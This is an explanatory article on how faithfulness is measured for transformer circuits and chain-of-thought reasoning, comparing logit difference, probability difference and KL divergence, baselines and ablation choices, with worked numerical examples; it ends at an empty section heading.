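# Effect sizes, baselines and cutoffs in faithfulness tests for circuits and chains of thought

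## What a faithfulness test does to a circuit and to a chain of thought

A faithfulness test checks an explanation of how a language model reached an output. The experimenter changes something inside the model or in its text and measures how much the output changes. Some researchers test circuits, which are small parts of a network that they believe are responsible for a particular behaviour. Others test chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Both groups turn the change in output into a faithfulness score, but a large change usually raises the score in one kind of test and lowers it in the other.

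### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so everything the model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

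The probabilities come at the very end of the computation. Before them the network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. An experimenter can read the output as logits, as probabilities or as the top-scoring token.

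Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each position. Each component adds its result to a running total that components in later layers take as input. The numbers the components produce on a given input are called the model's activations.

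### Circuits, chains of thought and faithfulness

A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from one component to another that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, an early model used in much of the circuit literature. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. The claim is useful because the subset is small enough to study.

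A chain of thought is an explanation that the model writes in ordinary language, so researchers don't have to search the network for it as they do for a circuit. People read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, and the model has it in context when it produces that answer. The text may influence the answer without being an accurate account, or vice versa.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation is the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

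An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced its predictions.

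Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Intervening and watching the output is one such proxy.

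### Testing a circuit: who gets the flowers?

The standard example for circuits is indirect object identification, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces two people, repeats the name of one as the giver, and stops where the recipient's name belongs. An example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should continue with "Mary". A model could do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads that carries out roughly these steps.

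To test such a proposal, the experimenter has to take the rest of the network out of action. This is ablation: replacing internal activations so that the information they carried is gone. In a common form it needs a second prompt. The original sentence is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt keeps its structure but removes what makes the answer recoverable, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Here no name occurs twice, and nothing points to Mary. The test then runs as follows:

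1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activations outside the circuit with the saved ones. The components in the circuit go on computing as usual.
3. Read the logits for "Mary" and "John", and compare them with those of the untouched model on the clean prompt.

If the preference for "Mary" remains, the circuit passes the test. Instead of the saved activations, Wang and colleagues inserted averages over many three-name sentences, and other researchers insert zeros.

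The corrupted prompt also determines which components a circuit needs in order to pass. Both prompts are in English, share a grammar and involve a store and flowers. Components that deal only with those features produce much the same activations on either prompt, so overwriting them has little effect, and a circuit can pass without them. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John", using a third name such as "Sally". Mary still appears in the corrupted prompt, so overwriting a component that only registers her name also has little effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring what individual components do. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

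### Testing a chain of thought: the Huhulians' televisions

To test a chain of thought, the experimenter can change the text and leave the network alone. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an algebra question about an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. Option D, one of five, is 7.2%.

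The model's reasoning has four sentences. It restates the 30%, then the 24%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names option D. When then prompted for the single most likely answer, the model gives D.

The experimenter then cuts the reasoning down to its first sentence, "30% of Huhulians own at least one TV", and asks for the answer again. If the model switches to B, 24%, the missing sentences made a difference, but if it still chooses D, it did not need the multiplication written out. Lanham and colleagues repeat this at every length, from no reasoning to the complete text, and record how often the answer matches the one given after the complete reasoning. They are looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces when its conclusion is already settled.

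Two details of the example affect what a change in the answer can mean. The question stays in the prompt throughout, so truncation removes the written working but never the two percentages. The last sentence of the full text also names the option, so when that sentence is present the model could answer by copying a letter. Besides truncating the text, Lanham and colleagues insert mistakes, reword the reasoning and replace it with filler dots.

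### The steps the two tests share

Overwriting attention heads and deleting sentences are very different operations, but the experiments around them have the same five steps.

| Step | Circuit | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | Overwrite activations outside the circuit | Cut, alter or replace the reasoning text |
| Measure the change in output | For example, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" | For example, whether the model picks a different option |
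| Compare with a baseline | The intact model, and often the model with every component ablated | The answer after the original reasoning |
| Average | Over many sentences of the same type | Over many questions, often with several reasoning texts for each |
| Apply a cutoff | Accept or reject the circuit | Call the reasoning faithful or unfaithful |

For circuits, Miller and colleagues list six decisions about the intervention alone: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what replacement value to insert, which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

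The measured change is hard to interpret without a baseline. A circuit that keeps a logit gap of 2 between "Mary" and "John" performs well if the intact model's gap is 2.1, but poorly if it is 6. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses another comparison, testing each circuit against 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

An average effect can hide differences between prompts. An average of one half may mean that the intervention did half the possible damage on every prompt, or all of it on half the prompts and none on the rest. Researchers then apply a cutoff to the average to classify the circuit or chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, although they disagree about whether faithfulness is a yes-or-no property. Every step involves a choice that can change the result, and the following sections discuss these choices in turn.

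### Sufficiency, necessity and the meaning of a large effect

Researchers usually call a circuit faithful if the output stays the same when they remove the rest of the model, and a chain of thought faithful if the answer changes when they damage the text. A large effect therefore counts against a circuit but in favour of a chain of thought.

The reason is that the two interventions hit different things. The circuit test removes what the explanation leaves out, and asks whether the circuit is sufficient: can it produce the behaviour without the rest? The chain-of-thought test damages the explanation itself, and asks whether the text is necessary: does the answer depend on it? Both ideas are older than either kind of test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, applied them to rationales, the snippets of an input that supposedly support a model's prediction. They defined two scores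 from the probability the model gives to its original prediction:

- comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability with the rationale removed
- sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the rationale kept

A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The usual chain-of-thought test resembles the comprehensiveness test, and the usual circuit test resembles the sufficiency test.

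Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose a component C switches on only if both A and B are on. Corrupting A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. But if the model starts from a corrupted prompt, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still off, so A is not sufficient. If C instead switches on when either A or B is on, A is sufficient, because restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. But it is not necessary, because corrupting it doesn't break the behaviour as long as B works.

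Wang and colleagues use an either-or arrangement of this kind to expose a weakness in the circuit test. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit passes the test when the experimenter ablates everything else, yet ablating that circuit and leaving the other in place changes nothing. The explanation is therefore faithful by the usual standard for circuits but fails the standard that people usually apply to chains of thought.

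Circuit researchers can also test necessity, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the circuit alone and for the model without the circuit, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is the score with everything ablated. For a perfect circuit, the first score is 1 and the second is 0. The paper calls the second score completeness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) has a differently scaled version called "kill", for which the ideal score is 1. Wang and colleagues instead call a circuit complete if it and the full model still behave alike when any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both.

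Even the meaning of "sufficient" depends on the test. In another invented example, Heimersheim and Nanda have a model complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the experimenter runs the model on random words and inserts only the neuron's activation from the clean prompt, the model outputs "Prize" and the neuron looks sufficient. But that activation already includes the information the head copied. If the experimenter instead runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything except the neuron, the model no longer outputs "Prize", because the neuron no longer receives "Nobel". This second test is stricter, and is the one described above for John and Mary.

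Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) draw the same distinction for chains of thought in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They describe two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the reasoning text and one a shortcut that bypasses it. The text is sufficient if it largely determines the answer, which they check by giving the text to a separate model, and necessary if perturbing it changes the answer. They also require that the prompt add almost no information about the answer once the text is known, a condition they, too, call completeness.

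The Huhulian reasoning is sufficient, because anyone who reads it will choose D. Whether it is necessary depends on whether the model could have multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 without writing it down. If it could, truncating the text would not change the answer, and the text would score badly even if the model had done the multiplication it describes. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can be unfaithful, and they use each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to establish faithfulness.

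## Logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence

Circuit researchers usually measure the change in a model's output by logit difference, probability difference or KL divergence, and other researchers have applied KL divergence to chains of thought. Which of two circuits scores better can depend on the measure, because each measure leaves out some information about the change.

### What each measure counts

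The logit difference is the gap between two of the raw scores:

LD = z(correct) − z(wrong)

In the flower sentence, the correct token is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Under the softmax, their logit difference equals ln(p(correct) / p(wrong)), the natural logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "John". It can be any real number. At 0 the two names are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds for "Mary" by about 2.7. The unit is the logit, which here is the same as the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. The other 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary don't enter the formula, so a circuit can preserve the full logit difference even if a third word becomes more likely than both names.

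The probability difference does the same with probabilities:

PD = p(correct) − p(wrong)

Probability difference has no unit and runs from −1 to 1. Either term can be a sum over many tokens, which helps when a prompt has more than one right answer. In the Greater-Than task, Hanna and colleagues give the model "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any ending from 42 to 99 makes sense. They add up the probabilities of those endings and subtract the probabilities of 00 to 41. Summing logits would be awkward here because there are 58 right endings and 42 wrong ones, so adding 5 to every logit would raise the difference between the two sums by 80 without changing any probability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) accordingly uses logit differences where each answer is one token and probability differences elsewhere.

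Probabilities are a weak measure near 0 and 1, where large changes in the logits barely affect them. If two tokens share all the probability, a logit difference of 3 corresponds to a probability difference of 0.905, 6 to 0.995, and 9 to 0.9998. An intervention that cuts the logit difference from 9 to 6 therefore reduces the odds twentyfold but lowers the probability difference by less than 0.005.

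KL divergence compares the two distributions as wholes:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i)), where the sum runs over all tokens i

For circuits, P is usually the intact model's distribution and Q the distribution after the intervention. The result is in nats. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. KL doesn't require choosing a right or a wrong answer, but it doesn't show what changed. It rises if the circuit's bias toward "Mary" is weaker or stronger than the model's, or if the circuit shifts probability among words unrelated to either name.

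Swapping P and Q also changes the result. D(P ‖ Q) is large when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that the model gives high probability, whereas D(Q ‖ P) is large when the circuit gives high probability to a token that the model gives almost none.

### Two circuits in opposite orders

The measures can give conflicting results even with a vocabulary of three tokens. Let A be the correct answer, B the chosen wrong answer and O any other token.

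| | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for A, B, O | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 4 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities of A, B, O | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 | 0.705, 0.035, 0.260 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 |
| Logit difference, A − B | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |
| Probability difference, A − B | 0.899 | 0.670 (75%) | 0.446 (50%) |
| KL divergence from the full model, in nats | 0 | 0.269 | 0.187 |
| Chosen token | A | A | A |

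By logit difference, circuit 1 is perfect and circuit 2 keeps only a third of the model's preference. By KL divergence, circuit 2 is closer to the model. The chosen token is A every time, so a test that only looks at the answer cannot separate them. (The percentages are plain shares of the full model's score; published faithfulness ratios usually subtract a baseline first.)

The ranking reverses because the circuits move probability to different tokens. Both lower the probability of A to 0.705, but circuit 1 moves the lost probability to O and circuit 2 moves it to B. The full model assigns B about seven times the probability of O, so moving probability to B departs less from the model's distribution. But it also lowers the logit difference more, because that metric compares A with B. With the direction of the KL divergence reversed, the values are 0.744 for circuit 1 and 0.295 for circuit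 2, so the order is the same but the gap is much wider.

Which circuit is better depends on what the researcher claims it explains. If the claim is only about how the model chooses between A and B, circuit 1 matches the model fully. But it is a poor account of what the model outputs, because it gives a 26% chance to a token the model almost never produces. If O's logit is raised from 4 to 6, the circuit outputs O and its KL divergence rises to 1.23 nats, yet it still recovers 100% of the logit difference.

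### The case for logit difference

In 2023 researchers had no common practice for choosing among these metrics, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared them in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They tested single components, not whole circuits. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, restored one component's activation from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the original output this recovered.

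Zhang and Nanda's main evidence concerns components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the recipient's name, so restoring either head should make the output worse. Zhang and Nanda corrupted each sentence by swapping the repeated name, which changed the right answer from "Mary" to "John". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

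Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed one of them. The corrupted prompt had already lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of about 0.027, and the missed head caused a drop of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then missed both heads, while logit difference still detected them.

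The choice of measure also affected where facts seemed to be stored. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at different tokens of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference.

They also consider a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names. This head may affect the output a lot, but it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John", so they would not count it as part of the circuit. Logit difference cancels the head's effect, but KL divergence still registers it because raising the logits of all names takes probability away from every other word.

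This argument depends on the premise that the circuit's job is to choose between two names. If the job is to predict the next word, the head that raises all names belongs in the circuit, and logit difference would wrongly leave it out. The experiments don't settle the choice of metric either, since they found the same two heads with KL and are evidence only against probability. Zhang and Nanda advised against probability, recommended logit difference, and called KL a reasonable choice for circuit discovery.

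Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) follow Zhang and Nanda's recommendation in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. They use logit difference for all their tasks, comparing the right answer with the one that would be right for the corrupted prompt. They concede that no measure is perfect and that the measure partly defines the task. For example, their multiple-choice questions have four options, but the score compares only two, so a circuit that no longer rejected the other two could still get full marks.

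### Why automated searches use KL

Logit difference requires a right and a wrong token, which are easy to name for the flower sentence but hard to name for the next word of a story. Conmy and colleagues, who published the automatic circuit-search algorithm ACDC in 2023, recommended KL divergence because it applies to every task, according to Hanna and colleagues. ACDC scores an edge by ablating it and measuring the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the intact model's, which requires prompts but no correct answers.

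KL divergence, however, works poorly with edge attribution patching, which many researchers use because ablating tens of thousands of edges in turn is slow. This method estimates every edge's effect at once from the gradient, or slope, of the measure on the clean prompt. On that prompt, the unaltered model's output is identical to the output it has to match, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0 and its gradient is also 0. Every edge would therefore get a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues solved this by averaging the gradients at five points along the path from the corrupted to the clean input, since the divergence is not at its minimum at most of these points. Logit difference doesn't have this problem because its gradient on the clean prompt is generally not zero.

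### Rounding errors and infinite values

A KL divergence is never negative, but computer programs can return negative values for it, and users of the neural network library PyTorch have reported them since 2019. The usual advice is to replace these values with zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't fix the underlying error, since many of the wrong values are positive and look normal.

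Circuit discovery is especially vulnerable to rounding error because most edges hardly matter and so have tiny scores. Yang and colleagues ablated single edges using a circuit library at its default 32-bit precision and compared the scores with 64-bit reference values. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. In GPT-2 small, 19% of the scores were wrong for indirect object identification and 46% for Greater-Than. In GPT-2 medium, 59% were wrong for indirect object identification. More than 9,000 scores across these three settings were negative.

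The cause is cancellation, which two tokens suffice to show. Let the intact model give each a probability of 0.5, and let the ablation change these to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms of the sum are

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.5001) = −0.00009999
0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4999) = +0.00010001

and together they make 0.00000002, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Each term is about 5,000 times larger than the answer, so a tiny error in either can swamp it. And tiny errors are unavoidable. At 32 bits, the nearest number the computer can store may lie up to 3 × 10⁻⁸ away from 0.5001, which is already more than the whole divergence. The problem gets worse quickly as effects shrink, because halving the change in the probabilities halves each term but divides the KL divergence by four.

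Using more digits for the final sum does not help if the probabilities that go into it have already lost the information. The repair by Yang and colleagues therefore starts from the logits and uses a different formula. Write w(i) for ln(p(i) / q(i)). Then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ q(i) × (w(i) exp(w(i)) − exp(w(i)) + 1)

The additional pieces add up to zero because the probabilities in P and in Q both sum to 1, so the result is the same in exact arithmetic. Each term in this sum is zero or positive. For small w(i), the bracket is about w(i)²/2, and the terms in the two-token example are roughly 10⁻⁸ each, so no large terms have to cancel. The program computes w(i) from differences between logits, which avoids the error from rounded probabilities. With this method, none of the 32-bit scores in the three GPT-2 settings was wrong.

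The errors affected scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same before and after the repair in all three settings. A circuit built from the top few hundred edges would therefore not change, though one built from every edge above a very low cutoff could. At 16-bit precision, which saves memory, the errors also affected the top of the ranking, and only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. GPT-2 medium was affected more than GPT-2 small because its typical score was about 30 times smaller. When researchers score a whole circuit, divergences are normally far too large for these errors to matter, as with the 0.187 and 0.269 nats above.

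KL divergence can also become infinite. This happens when the circuit's probability for some token is exactly 0 and the model's is not, because the ratio p(i) / q(i) then has a zero in the denominator. In theory the softmax never produces a zero, but computers round very small numbers down to zero. At 32 bits this happens to a token whose logit is roughly 104 below the highest one. Wu and colleagues got infinite KL values on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and observed such zeros even at 64 bits. They left KL out of their main results, although the KL experiments they ran led to qualitatively the same conclusions. Working from logits also avoids this failure, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is an ordinary number even when the probability is too small to store.

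### KL divergence on chains of thought

A measure that doesn't require specifying a correct answer is also attractive for chains of thought, where the final answer may be a number, a letter or a piece of code. To study whether information reaches the answer through the reasoning text or around it, Jia and colleagues compute two KL divergences. Each compares the model's usual distribution over answers with its distribution when the answer tokens are prevented from attending to one part of the context.

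- KL-DE = D(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given reasoning alone). DE stands for direct effect. A low value means that the prompt adds little once the reasoning is there.
- KL-Nec = D(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given prompt alone). A high value is meant to show that the reasoning was necessary.

To check these measures, they added hints to difficult science questions and gave them to two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. They kept the questions on which the hint changed the answer and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4% of Qwen's cases and 54.3% of DeepSeek's, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the models in the wrong order, because removing the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

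KL-DE was unstable in another experiment, on a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair faulty code. By the end of training, very little uncertainty remained in the model's answers, and KL-DE fluctuated with it. They attributed this to the difficulty of comparing sharply peaked distributions, which the formula makes plausible. If the model gives one answer a probability close to 1, the divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability of the same answer after the intervention. The divergence is 6.9 nats if q is one in a thousand and 13.8 if q is one in a million, so the score doubles even though the answer's probability is close to zero in both cases.

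For these reasons, Jia and colleagues prefer gradient-based measures. They calculate how strongly a small change in each token's vector would affect the model's loss on its answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity across all tokens, and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share. Both measures ranked Qwen and DeepSeek in the expected order, and Grad-DE changed much more smoothly than KL-DE as the answers became certain.

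This is rather weak evidence for gradients. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Acknowledging hints is also an odd standard for judging KL-Nec, which concerns whether a model needs its reasoning text, because a model can mention a hint in its reasoning and still be able to answer without that reasoning. Grad-Nec ranked the models correctly by the same standard, but that may be luck. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. An answer may not respond to a slight change in the reasoning and still depend on it, just as the slope of KL is zero on the clean prompt even for edges that matter.

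The evidence that KL-DE is unstable for near-certain answers is stronger, since it doesn't depend on comparing two models. This instability matters in practice because reinforcement learning tends to produce such answers. Jia and colleagues still use KL as a secondary measure, especially for models whose weights are not public. For those models, they give the prompt and the reasoning to a separate open model and compute the divergences there. But KL-Nec then shows whether the open model needs the reasoning, which is weak evidence about the model that wrote it.

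### When the measures agree

One large set of experiments suggests that results depend less on the measure than the disagreements so far might imply. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using resampled data, reworded prompts and different settings. For each circuit they recorded the KL divergence and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. They state that the two were highly correlated in all experiments, but give no coefficient.

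Some of their detailed results fit this well. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of replacement values raised the circuit error on Greater-Than from 0.20 to 0.41 and made the KL divergence nine times as large. The results for GPT-2 small fit less well. On indirect object identification, the circuits from resampled data had an average error of 11% and a KL divergence of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With reworded prompts the error was only 1%, but the divergence was 35 times higher. These averages come from different prompts, so they are not strictly comparable. On subject-verb agreement, Méloux and colleagues list a KL divergence of 0 next to an error of 8%, although an exact KL of 0 would mean identical distributions and therefore no changed answers.

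The divergences also generally look too small. One Llama circuit changed the answer on 69% of prompts with a listed KL of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶. With a divergence that small, a token's probability could move by only about 0.002 on average, which could not change so many answers unless the leading tokens were almost tied. Perhaps the software averaged over the vocabulary, as PyTorch's KL function does by default, instead of summing. Multiplying by Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens gives about 1.2 nats, which is much more plausible. This error would not affect correlations within one model, but readers could not treat the values as nats or compare them between models with different vocabulary sizes.

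Even so, one would expect a high correlation in many experiments. If two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the KL divergence depends only on the logit differences of the model and the circuit. Among circuits with a smaller logit difference than the model's, those with the smallest then have the largest divergence and the most flipped answers. The same holds in the three-token example as long as O has little probability. A circuit with logits of 4, 2 and 0 recovers 67% of the logit difference with a divergence of 0.034 nats, which is better than circuit 2 on both measures. A sample that includes some badly damaged circuits will also show a correlation, because those circuits do poorly on every measure.

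The measures are less likely to agree on circuits that are all fairly good, which is where researchers most need help choosing. Such circuits may have the same error but quite different divergences, because probabilities can shift noticeably without changing any answer. On prompts where the model is almost undecided, a tiny divergence is enough to flip the answer. Logit difference and KL disagree when a circuit gives the right answer a larger logit advantage than the model does, which raises both numbers, although a high logit difference counts as good and a high KL as bad. They can also disagree when ablation moves probability to tokens outside the chosen pair, as in circuit 1. Experimenters who report logit differences can check for this by recording how much probability the circuit gives to all other tokens.

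## Faithfulness ratios for circuits and the baselines they rest on

To judge a circuit, researchers usually divide its score by the full model's. Often they first subtract the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. The result also depends on what they insert in place of the ablated activations and how they average over prompts, although it looks like a percentage of the model's behaviour.

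### The plain ratio and the 87% result

The simplest version has no baseline except the full model:

plain ratio = LD(circuit) / LD(full model)

LD(circuit) is the logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues used it to score their circuit for indirect object identification. On 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. With the other attention heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, or about 3.1. The circuit has 26 heads, each active only at certain token positions, and includes 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

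Wang and colleagues measured the 87% for these 26 attention heads with every MLP in the network still running. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task.

The plain ratio is zero when the two names are equally likely. That zero point makes sense for a choice between two names, but not for every measure. If a model has to pick one of three sports and the measure is accuracy, guessing already scores 33%. The logit difference of a model with everything ablated also may not be 0. If that model still gives "Mary" the higher logit, part of the circuit's score doesn't come from the circuit.

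### The empty circuit as the zero point

The normalised ratio deals with this by subtracting the empty circuit's score from both numbers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is any measure of the output, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the empty circuit. If the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, the empty circuit behaves exactly like the intact model on that prompt, as Hanna and colleagues point out, because nothing from the clean prompt gets through. The experimenter can then measure m(∅) by running the intact model once on the corrupted prompt and reading off the logits for "Mary" and "John". If the replacement values are zeros or averages, usually no prompt produces the same state, so the experimenter has to ablate everything to measure m(∅).

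A ratio of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same score, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one. Ratios can also fall outside this range, as do 125 of the 817 that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) list in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A negative ratio means that the circuit favours the right answer less than the empty circuit does. The lowest ratio, −0.85, is for a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences with three people, which Rai and colleagues tested on the same type of sentence they had used to find it. A ratio above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that lower the right name's logit.

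Whether a ratio of 1.2 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model, and they propose a separate score for each. A value above 1 can be good when the goal is to find the parts that help with a task. As an explanation of the model, though, a circuit that scores 1.2 is as far off as one that scores 0.8, which is why Wu and colleagues report |1 − f|, which they call unfaithfulness.

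The choice of zero point can change the ratio a lot. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3:

| Score of the empty circuit | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 50% |
| 0 | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) | 75% |
| −2 | (3 + 2) / (4 + 2) | 83% |

The circuit's output is the same in each row. If the circuit scores below the full model, lowering the baseline raises the circuit's faithfulness ratio.

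The flower sentence shows how the corrupted prompt sets the zero point. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", the model finds John and Mary about equally likely, so the empty circuit scores around 0. If the corrupted prompt has Mary buying the flowers, the right answer becomes "John" and the empty circuit scores well below 0. If that score is −4 and the full model's is 4, a circuit with no preference between the names gets (0 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 50%. Saying that this circuit recovers half of the model's behaviour would be misleading, because it cannot do the task. Mueller and colleagues use the corrupted prompt's answer as the wrong one, so a middling ratio in their benchmark may also come from a circuit with no preference.

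The table artificially keeps the circuit's score at 3. In a real experiment, the replacement values also fill everything outside the circuit while the circuit is being tested, so changing them changes m(C) as well as m(∅). With Mary as the buyer in the corrupted prompt, the ablated components push towards "John", and the circuit's logit difference might drop from 3 to 1. With an empty-circuit score of −2, the ratio would then be 50% instead of 83%. It is hard to predict whether a new replacement value will raise or lower the ratio.

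Miller and colleagues found a real case in a circuit that another group had identified in the open model Pythia-2.8B. The model completes sentences such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and only football, basketball and baseball count as answers. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation with an average, the model named the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, the model's accuracy was 0%, because these activations favor a particular wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy also fell to 0% with these replacement values. Both the circuit's score and its zero point can therefore depend on the replacement value. This doesn't refute the other group, which only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

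### What each replacement value removes

The output of an attention head near the end of the flower sentence might encode both that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. Ablation methods differ in which of these pieces of information they remove.

| Replacement value | "The next word is a name" | "The name is Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Gone | Gone |
| Original plus random noise | Blurred | Blurred |
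| Average over sentences with three different names | Kept | Gone |
| Activation from one such sentence | Kept | Replaced by another name |

Setting an activation to zero removes the most, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this, and their results with zeros were noisy. Zero may also lie far outside the range the model normally produces, in which case the model can fail at the task even if the ablated component had nothing to do with it.

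In the Eiffel Tower experiments, researchers added noise to the vectors representing the subject's tokens. The noise weakens the original signal without fully removing it, and can also push activations outside their usual range.

An average removes whatever varies among its prompts and keeps whatever they share. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Ordinary sentences from the task all repeat a name, so their average would have preserved the repetition, which the circuit has to detect. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. An average over ordinary web text would presumably remove even the information that a name comes next, and would act more like zeros in this respect.

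The average of a thousand real activations may be a value that the model never produces on any prompt. Resampling, which inserts an activation from another prompt instead, avoids this problem because the model does produce that value. But the inserted activation also carries content from the other prompt, such as the name "Nora". Researchers can limit this disruption by pairing each prompt with a corrupted version that differs in only a word or two. They have to design these pairs by hand for each task, however, and for many behaviours it isn't clear what the corrupted version should be.

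### Optimal ablation

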